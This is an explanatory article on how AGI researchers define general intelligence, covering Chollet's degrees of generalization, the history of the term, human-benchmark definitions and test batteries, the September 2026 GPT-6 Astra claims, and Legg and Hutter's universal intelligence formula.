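# General intelligence in AGI research: what it means, and why it could not simply be programmed

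## What general intelligence means and what the question assumes

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across a wide range of domains, including ones the learner was never prepared for. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine with that ability. Researchers disagree about how to make either definition precise, and some would add a comparison with human performance.

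Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a bee cannot build a dam. People have no instinct for either structure, yet they can learn to build both. They have also learned to play the piano, solve equations and steer spacecraft, which evolution cannot have prepared them for. The human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two species share most of their DNA, yet humans outdo chimpanzees in almost all of these fields at once. That would be a strange coincidence if each field needed its own inherited machinery. It is much less strange if the fields share some mental work that humans do better. "General intelligence" means the ability to do that work, whatever it turns out to consist of. The human advantage could come from better ways of learning, a larger brain, or a dozen changes together.

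Human intelligence is general only within limits. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that people are bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers and cannot really handle spatial puzzles in four dimensions. People do nearly as well as possible at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. Chollet thinks human intelligence is general only in the way the human body is. The body evolved for running on the savanna and can also climb Everest and swim the English Channel, but it could not survive on Venus. On this view, generality is a matter of degree.

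### Breadth, level and process

People discussing general intelligence often conflate how many domains a system can handle (its breadth), how well it performs in them (its level) and how it acquired its skill (the process). This does a lot of harm when they are discussing machines, but little when they are discussing people, because a person who performs well at many things has usually learned to do them.

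Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess at an extremely high level but had almost no breadth. Chollet notes that its builders had learned how to make a chess-playing machine, and that neither the machine nor the knowledge carried over to anything except similar board games.

An intelligence could in principle be broad without reaching a high level, though this is harder to picture because humans, the familiar example of broad intelligence, are also the most intelligent animals. Peter Voss's *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), one of the earliest papers to use the abbreviation AGI, describes general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything". It applies the concept to animal-like as well as human ability, and treats generality as a continuum. A machine that could learn many kinds of new tasks, each about as well as a crow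 might, would be broad but far below human level.

Process is also distinct from the other two, though less obviously. A human grandmaster and a chess program can play equally well but have acquired the skill differently. Nobody is born knowing chess, so the grandmaster must have learned it, using an ability that could have been applied to law or engineering instead. People therefore reasonably treat strong chess as a sign of a good mind. That inference fails for a program whose engineers worked out how to play and wrote the result down. Chollet argues that the general ability in this case belonged to the engineers, and he compares the finished program to the ink and paper that carry a mathematical proof.

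Adding more skills does not fix this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, illustrated this in 2013 with an imaginary "Kludge AI", a clumsy bundle of the best single-purpose programs then available. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. Many people have similarly uneven abilities, and the bundle would have a fair amount of breadth. But MIRI's *What is AGI?* says it would lack general intelligence, because it would not necessarily be able to solve problems outside its collection or apply what it learned in one domain to another.

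A long-standing complaint against this line of thought is that critics keep changing the standard. Whenever a computer does something that seemed to need intelligence, they reply that it wasn't really thinking. The AI historian Pamela McCorduck described this pattern, which people in the field call the "AI effect". Chollet answers that the critics have a point but put it badly. He argues that a chess program is the product of an intelligent process, and that watching it play does not show that the same process goes on inside it. He also concedes that if the aim is only a machine that plays chess, then chess skill is the right thing to measure, however the machine acquired it. The process starts to matter when the machine has to deal with things its makers did not plan for.

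### Where the term AGI came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. He meant AI systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace human intelligence in practically any industrial or military operation. His examples include running a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. This is the earliest known definition, and it already compares machines with people. Gubrud did not think the machines had to copy the brain or be conscious, though. He expected them to develop in unfamiliar forms and to bypass human equivalence rather than stop at it.

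The phrase did not catch on at that point. It came up again around 2002, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were looking for a title for a book about machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that he thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial and emailed friends for something better, and that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In an interview, MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he says that the phrase lacked the pizazz of "Artificial Life" but was the best suggestion he got. He learned of Gubrud's paper only later. Voss wrote his essay as a chapter for the book, and the version that went online in August 2002 gives the book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial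 General Intelligence*, which combines the old name with the new one. Springer published Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* in November 2006 with a copyright date of 2007, and most people cite the later year.

In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the editors, Pennachin and Goertzel, wanted above all to distinguish their subject from what most AI researchers were doing. In the opening chapter, they call most of the field "narrow AI", meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialized area, such as playing chess, diagnosing illness, driving a car or proving theorems. They do not mean this as an insult, and they grant that some of these programs do their jobs extremely well.

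They also wanted to avoid "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for roughly the same goal. Its natural opposite is "weak AI", and Goertzel thought it silly to call Deep Blue weak. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. John Searle had given the claim that name in order to attack it, and AGI as Goertzel uses the term doesn't imply it.

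The word "general" also recalls an older idea in psychology. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on different ones, and he proposed a single underlying factor, *g*. Goertzel counts this association as a strength of the name, but it can also mislead, because *g* describes how people differ from one another, while AGI researchers hope to build the ability that separates people in general from other animals.

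### Writing behaviour and training it

In 1958 Friedberg, an early experimenter with machines that learn, wrote that there are only two ways to get a machine to translate languages or practise a profession. People must either reduce the activity to a science so exact that they can tell the machine precisely how to do it, or build a machine that can do it without being told how. Chollet quotes this with approval.

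Programming in the everyday sense means telling the machine how to do a task. Programmers decide what should happen in each circumstance and write it out as rules. For example, a simple customer-service chatbot displays the opening hours if a message contains the words "opening hours". Such a program is only as good as its programmers' foresight, so a customer who asks when the shop shuts may not get an answer.

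Training is a way of managing without the rules. The programmers still write code, but the code describes how to learn from examples and leaves the examples to settle what the system does. What changes during learning is usually a neural network, a large formula built from simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers *x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant *b*, and passes the total through a simple fixed function *f*:

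*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

One unit can do very little. A great many of them, feeding their outputs to one another, can turn the pixels of a photograph into the word "cat". The weights start out random and the first answers are worthless. The training procedure measures the error, *L*, works out for each weight which way a small change would reduce it, and moves the weight a little in that direction:

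*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the step size. After a huge number of these steps, the network labels cats well, although nobody has written a rule about whiskers. Engineers then normally freeze the weights.

A large language model is a very big neural network of this kind. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. They usually then train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers, which turns it into an assistant like ChatGPT.

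Reinforcement learning is a form of training used when nobody can supply the right answer but the result can be scored. The system tries actions and receives a reward when they work out, such as a point for winning a game. The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that actions that led to reward become more likely. People can train a system to play a game this way without knowing the best move in each position, as long as they can recognise a win. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the leading players of the board game Go, learned partly this way.

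Training a system on data does not necessarily make it general. Chollet's example is a hypothetical table that stores many situations from a video game, each with a good action, and handles any new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. The table learns from data, in the sense that new entries improve its play, and with enough entries it could master any game for which somebody can generate unlimited examples. But its ability to handle unfamiliar situations depends entirely on its rule for judging similarity, which doesn't change as entries are added. More data therefore makes the table more skilled but no more general. Deciding whether real neural networks are much better than this table requires evidence beyond high scores on the task they were trained for.

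### Degrees of generalization

How a system copes with novelty would settle the question. Chollet defines generalization as the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. A program may handle a case it has never encountered because its developer anticipated it, so he also considers a stricter version, in which the situation must be new to both the system and the people who built it. He then distinguishes four degrees of generalization.

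A system can perform perfectly without generalizing at all. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by searching every possible continuation never loses, but it also never has to handle anything new, because the rules of the game fix all the positions in advance.

Local generalization means handling new cases of a familiar task. Chollet's example is an image classifier that trains on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs, then sorts ones it has not seen. Its makers know that it will be given small images of cats and dogs, but not which ones. If it is given a picture of a horse, it will still label it a cat or a dog.

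A system with broad generalization can handle a whole category of related tasks without further human help, including situations its creators could not have foreseen. Examples would be a car that could drive itself anywhere ("level 5" in the industry's jargon) and a robot that could walk into a stranger's kitchen and make a cup of coffee, a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A system with extreme generalization can handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet's example is human beings, and possibly some other intelligent species.

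In 2019 Chollet judged that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had produced only local generalization, and that arguably not even the most advanced systems had reached broad generalization. His scale has held up better than his placement of systems on it, which predates ChatGPT and needs checking again for each new generation of systems.

### Two assumptions

Anyone who asks why researchers could not simply program general intelligence is taking two things for granted.

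One assumption is that "general" means "human-level". Many researchers write as if it did. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, a proposed roadmap for the field, shortens "human-level artificial general intelligence" to "AGI" in its first sentence. Goertzel's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), a survey, gives the aim as general intelligence comparable to that of humans and perhaps eventually greater. This is understandable, since humans are the only clear example. But Wang and Goertzel, introducing a collection on the foundations of AGI, describe intelligence as a general-purpose capability that extends to fundamentally new areas, a description that doesn't refer to human performance. If human performance defines the goal, a machine with a long enough list of human-level skills might count as an AGI even if it could learn nothing further, while a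 machine that could learn everything, but slowly and rather badly, would not.

The other assumption is that attempts to program general intelligence have failed. This is true of attempts to write out the rules by hand. But a trained network is also a program, since it is software running on a computer, and people wrote the procedure that trained it even though nobody wrote out its behaviour. By 2023, some researchers and industry figures claimed that early forms of AGI already existed, and they were referring to trained systems.

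## Definitions that use people as the yardstick

Most published definitions of AGI compare a machine with people, but they differ over which human activities count and which people the machine has to match. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia both said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Their claim is true under some definitions but not others.

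### Paid work

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested in 2005 that a machine with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks that people do for pay. One advantage of this "employment test" is that employers already have ways of judging whether somebody can do a job. The test is also very broad, because paid work ranges from unblocking drains to drafting contracts.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) find the same idea in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is stricter than Nilsson's because equalling people is not enough, but looser because the systems can fail at some of the work. Taken literally, it describes something closer to an artificial workforce than an artificial person,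 because no human being outperforms other people at most of the work in an economy. A good surgeon, for example, usually can't fly an airliner or negotiate a merger.

Checking whether a system meets this definition would be hard. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argues in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She also asks why economic value should set the threshold for intelligence. Automation itself changes which work is valuable. Once software does a job for almost nothing, that job makes up a smaller share of the economy, and the work that remains valuable is the work machines still do badly. A system's success could therefore keep it from meeting the definition.

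Other companies use similar wording but cover different tasks. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) quotes Google's version, AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", which leaves out physical work. Microsoft describes AGI as AI that can match people at all tasks. Fletcher and Khan point out that any of these definitions could be comparing AI with the best person at each task, an average person or one picked at random. In chess, that choice decides whether the machine has to play as well as the world champion or only as well as somebody who barely knows the rules.

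Some versions replace the comparison with a measure based on money. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI". He would say it had arrived once AI agents could get hired for half of all jobs, weighted by pay, without revealing that they are AI. His definition at least describes a procedure, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly settled on a cruder threshold of $100 billion in profits. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone has also earned billions without being generally intelligent.

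### Levels of performance

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones, and the other ranks performance in six levels: No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. A chess program can therefore be rated Superhuman as a narrow system without moving up the general scale. The paper deliberately grades systems by what they can do, not how they do it.

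An "emerging AGI" is a system that is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and her colleagues put ChatGPT and Google's Gemini at this level. By their definition, the lowest level of AGI was already in use in 2023, and the interesting question became which level a system had reached.

The grid separates breadth from level, which the employment definitions do not. Its weak point is how it measures breadth. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* notes that the proposal leaves open which tasks to use, how many of them a system must perform to count as general, and how to establish the human skill level for comparison. These gaps matter most for uneven systems. A model that programs like an expert but reads a clock face like a small child could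 be placed at several different levels, depending on which tasks the examiner picks.

### A battery of mental tests

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to supply the missing list of tasks. They define an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the range of its mental abilities and how good it is at each. They mean a single adult, so a machine does not need the combined expertise of every profession, and they leave out physical skills. They call this "human-level" AI and distinguish it from "economy-level" AI, which is what the OpenAI charter describes.

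To turn the phrase into a test, they adopted the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which most modern intelligence tests draw on. Psychologists developed it over more than a century by giving people many tests and working out which scores rise and fall together. Scores that move closely together point to a narrow ability, such as linking a name to a face. The model groups narrow abilities into broad ones, such as memory or visual processing, and many psychologists place a general factor above those.

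Hendrycks and colleagues score systems out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten broad domains, divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), 2 for understanding what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. The test of adaptation is a card-sorting game in which the player has to work out an unstated rule from being told whether each choice is right or wrong. Human examiners judge each ability with the best tests available at the time. The framework lists tasks, and doing well on one published set of questions does not prove that a system has mastered a task. Hendrycks and colleagues advise examiners to reword questions in case a company has trained its model on the originals.

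They scored two OpenAI models this way, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
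| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scores 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57. It got full marks for mathematics but none for adaptation or for long-term memory storage, which means retaining new information from recent experience, such as the name of someone you met yesterday. These two parts of the battery most directly involve learning something new, and they make up only 11 of the 100 points.

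A system could therefore be perfect in nine domains, retain nothing from one day to the next, and score 90. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such a system would suffer from a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the score for each domain as well as the total. They reserve the term AGI for a score of 100, so 90 still falls short. But a score of 90 makes the system look close to AGI, which may be quite wrong if its other abilities depend on the missing one.

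Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, blames the averaging. Adding up the domains lets strength in one make up for weakness in another, and he doubts that general intelligence works like that. His alternative starts from a family of averages. For *n* domain scores *s*₁, *s*₂, … *s*ₙ, each out of 100, and a chosen exponent *p*, the average is:

*M*ₚ = [ (*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n* ]^(1/*p*)

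With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores lower the result more. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* scores. A single zero makes that product zero, so the system with nine perfect scores and no lasting memory drops from 90 to 0.

Fourati's own measure is the average of *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24 and GPT-4 scores 7, compared with ordinary averages of 58 and 27. (His total for GPT-5 is one point above the published 57.) He also gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. A zero among its ten scores would normally make that mean zero, but he replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth. The 16 depends more on this floor than on GPT-5, since a floor a thousand times smaller would have halved it.

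Penalizing zeros also causes a problem, because a deaf adult might score zero for auditory processing and so have a geometric mean of zero, even though deaf people are as generally intelligent as anyone else. The ordinary average handles this case better, but it would still give a deaf person at most 90, which is below the threshold. Someone who can't hear can take in information in other ways, but it is much harder to see what could replace the ability to retain anything new. Neither formula can represent this difference, because both treat the ten domains as interchangeable.

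These scores are also getting old. In August 2026 the framework's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no model released that year had an official score. Other people can score models themselves, but the result then depends on the examiner's judgement as well as on the model. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues considered a score of 100 unlikely within a year.

### What the g factor measures

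Building a battery from human intelligence tests can make it seem that psychologists already know what general intelligence is, namely the *g* factor that Spearman proposed in 1904. The evidence for *g* as a statistical pattern is very good. Test scores correlate with one another across many cultures and kinds of test, and a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the differences in people's scores.

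The explanation for this pattern is much less certain. Tests may correlate because they all depend on one underlying capacity, such as how fast the brain works. They could also correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities, or because abilities strengthen one another during childhood. In the last two cases *g* would be a useful summary, like a price index, but would not cause anything.

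Whichever explanation is right, *g* concerns differences among people. In the simplest version, the score *x* of person *i* on test *j* is:

*x*ᵢⱼ = *μ*ⱼ + *λ*ⱼ*g*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *μ*ⱼ is the average score on the test, *g*ᵢ is the person's standing on the general factor, *λ*ⱼ is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and *e*ᵢⱼ is everything else. Psychologists subtract the average before they look for *g*, which removes whatever all people have in common. Almost every adult can follow a story about people they have never met, so this ability contributes very little to *g*, although it is a large part of what separates people from chimpanzees. Researchers have also found evidence of a general factor in mice, so having one cannot be what enables a species to build spacecraft.

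This creates a problem for anyone who gives human tests to machines. A short test is informative about a person because people who are good at what it covers tend to be good at many things it leaves out. We can't assume that the same is true of a language model. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in the Scientific American article, a machine that scores well on an exam can't necessarily do what a person with the same score could do. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model might also miss some abilities because it came from studying how people differ. An ability that everyone has to about the same degree may never have shown up as a factor, even if it is very hard for a machine.

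Researchers can measure whether AI models that do well at one kind of task also do well at others. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) treated 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025 as test-takers, using their scores on 14 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. He then looked for the single weighted combination of scores that captured the most variation between models. On a core set of five benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, for which 19 models had complete results, this one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, far more than *g* accounts for in people.

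Much of this correlation comes from general progress. Newer models tend to score higher than older ones on all the benchmarks, so the scores correlate even if the abilities are unrelated. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the figure fell to 77 per cent. Using four of the benchmarks, he also found that the factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent over the following six months and 64 per cent after that, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before they answer. Krakauer takes the fall as a sign that models are becoming more specialized.

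That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The last period contains only four models, and Krakauer himself calls the results provisional. A high figure also wouldn't show that any of the models was general. Even if every model were bad at everything, their scores could correlate very strongly if some were slightly less bad than others. And all the benchmarks in the core set are question-and-answer or programming tests, so they can't show whether these skills go together with lasting memory or the ability to navigate a kitchen.

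### Are people general at all?

All the definitions above take people as the example of general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues, a group that includes the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, think this is a mistake. They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people can't easily notice what they can't do. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time. Computers beat him easily, and writing a program that can do so is no longer particularly hard. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it.

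This shows that people are limited in their level of performance, which few would deny, but it is much weaker evidence that they are limited in breadth. Carlsen learned chess with an ability he could have used in other fields, and the program that beats him has no such ability. Tasks that people can hardly learn at all are better evidence for LeCun's side. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, and Chollet's four-dimensional puzzles are another example.

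According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied in 2025 that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universally intelligent system would act intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis seems to use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compares the brain in this respect to a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and calls brains "extremely general".

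Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. They aren't sure that a brain is equivalent to a Turing machine even in principle. In practice, a brain has limited time, memory and attention, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

People can indeed master only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. Suppose a task is to answer yes or no on the basis of 100 facts, each of which is either true or false. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of facts, and any assignment of answers to those combinations is a possible task. Almost all of these tasks have no pattern, so the only way to master one is to memorize about 10³⁰ answers. No brain or computer can do that. If this limit meant that people were not general, no physical system would be, and the word could not distinguish a person from a chess program, which is what people use it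 for.

Hassabis's argument has the opposite weakness. With unlimited memory, a home computer from the 1980s would also be equivalent to a Turing machine, and nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. Being able to carry out any computation is different from being able to discover the right one from experience. Hassabis needs evidence that people can do the second, and the best evidence is still the long list of things they have learned to do.

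Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, goes further than LeCun. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American. Different problems need different abilities, and some of these conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but that flexibility makes them poor at long-term planning. This is a good objection to the idea of a single faculty that does everything, but a weaker one to general intelligence as the ability to learn across many domains, because that ability could consist of many parts, some of which conflict.

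Another objection is that "human" names no fixed level. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that people vary too much in ability, education, culture and access to tools for "human-level" to have a definite meaning, and he calls it "a sociological comparison". He proposes to define generality relative to a stated set of tasks:

*G*(*A*) = 𝔼[ Π(*τ*, *A*; *B*) ], with *τ* drawn from *μ*

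The generality of a system *A* is its average performance Π on tasks *τ*, where *μ* specifies how often each kind of task comes up and *B* limits the time, memory, data and tools the system may use. The same system may score differently if *μ* or *B* changes. On this view, the claim that a machine "is an AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies these terms.

What a "well-educated adult" can do also changes over time. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, points out in the same Scientific American article that secondary-school pupils who pass calculus do something that was out of reach for people a few hundred years ago. He doesn't think they are necessarily more intelligent, since humanity has accumulated more knowledge and changed what it teaches. But the example also supports Hassabis. If essentially the same brains could learn farming in one century and calculus in another,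 they were more general than anyone could have seen from what they did in the first.

An arbitrary reference point can still be useful. The Celsius scale sets zero at the freezing point of water, and it still works well for measuring temperature. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise choose a reference person and specify what that person can do, so others can check their definition, even if a different choice would have been just as reasonable. Majumdar's complaint applies much more strongly to people who call a machine human-level without specifying which humans they mean or at which tasks.

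### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said people might one day look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, perhaps with this model, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted, "AGI has arrived." *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the research organization AGI Society, points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

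Both had been more specific earlier in the year. R&D World reported that Brockman put himself "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years, meaning an AI that could handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer but would still be uneven. Huang had already said that AGI existed, but his example was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, which few of the definitions above would count as AGI. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

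Before Brockman's remarks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", although he also said that it was "sort of" here, or at least close. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the term was not so irrelevant to a company that needs to raise money, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nvidia is one of its major partners. These financial interests are a reason to want a definition before accepting the claims, though they don't make the claims false.

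Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, answered Huang within hours. According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, he wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He also cited a list of ten very different tasks he had drawn up with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They had agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of people. It adds that Marcus had already helped to write a definition in Hendrycks's paper.

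The AGI Society compared each proposed test with the results available for Astra. It found strong evidence on some dimensions and none on others, and concluded that no test of AGI is generally accepted. For the imitation game, Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models. OpenAI's own figures were uneven. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Brockman had also pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the software around the model, and ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

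The society also warned against crediting one system with the achievements of another. Within days of the release, OpenAI announced a proposed proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalize and check it. If the proof holds up, it will be an impressive result for the company, but it cannot count towards Astra's generality.

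Others had claimed well before September that AGI had arrived, for reasons unrelated to Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI was already here because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas repeats the argument in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He says the first large language models were general though barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. Goertzel agrees at least that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Goldfeder and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2026) as also claiming that AGI has arrived and that language alone is enough for intelligence, but disagree, arguing that language alone won't pass Wozniak's coffee test.

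Forrester based its yes on a definition it had written in August 2025. Under that definition, software is AGI if it can pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, working with people and machines, and building tools. The first stage, "competent AGI", only requires a system to be effective within a specific domain under close supervision. Astra may well meet that requirement, but it is strange to call a system general for working in one domain under supervision.

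The verdicts on Astra in September 2026 come out as follows:

| Definition | What it requires | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Doing the jobs people do for pay | No, if manual jobs count |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | None: benchmark scores do not compare it with workers across the economy |
| *Levels of AGI* | A level of performance across a wide range of tasks | Yes at the lowest level; no agreed tasks for placing it higher |
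| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100 points across ten domains | No published score; probably no |
| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | At least eight successes out of ten | Unproven, according to Marcus |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Open-ended abilities without specific training | Yes, as for models since 2023 |
| Forrester, first stage | Effective work in one domain under supervision | Yes, barely |

The answer under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is "probably no" because Astra may lack lasting memory. Forrester says that AGI is here, but also notes that what Astra learned during the ARC test disappeared when the run ended. If the same happens in ordinary use, Astra would lose most or all of the 10 points for memory storage, however well it did in other areas.

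## Definitions that measure learning and adaptation

Definitions that compare machines with people mostly measure what a system can already do. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, gave the field such a goal in 1968 when he defined AI as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Chollet argues that this definition led to a paradox, in which researchers became very good at building machines that do such tasks without being intelligent. John McCarthy, another founder, wanted machines that could do tasks they had never seen and that nobody had prepared them for.

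McCarthy's goal doesn't mention human performance, but it is harder to test because the examiner has to measure learning as well as knowledge. Most intelligence tests record only what people can do at the time, so someone who learns very quickly but has had little schooling may appear unintelligent. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter call these tests "static". In a "dynamic" test, the examiner sets a series of problems, gives feedback after each attempt and sees how well the person adapts. This takes much more of the examiner's time and leaves more room for bias, but a computer can do the examiner's job when the test-taker is a machine.

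### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that perceives and acts, such as an animal, a person or a program. Legg and Hutter then turned their definition into a formula.

The agent first has to find out what its goal is. You can explain a goal to a person but not to a dog, so dog trainers use treats. Legg and Hutter similarly give the agent rewards, as in reinforcement learning. After each action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. Their example is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess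 one head every time. If the coins are badly biased, a different guess may be better, and an intelligent player would notice this after a while and switch.

It is less obvious how to compare agents that learn at different speeds. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 points to 36. After 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter let each environment settle how much speed matters. They allow it to pay out no more than 1 in total, so an environment that favours speed can pay most of its reward early. The value of agent *π* in environment *μ* is then:

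*V*(*π*, *μ*) = 𝔼[ *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + … ] ≤ 1

Here *r*₁ is the reward in the first round, *r*₂ the reward in the second, and so on, and 𝔼 means the average over all possible random outcomes.

A "wide range of environments" means every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next number is 58. The evidence doesn't rule out 58, but people answer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler.

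To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K*, because a very short program can print zeros in a loop. A trillion random digits have a high *K*, because there is usually no shorter way to describe them than to write them all out. *K*(*μ*) is the length of the shortest program that describes environment *μ*. Each extra bit halves the weight of the environment, which gives the universal intelligence Υ of agent *π*:

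Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sign Σ means that we add up the results for all the environments.

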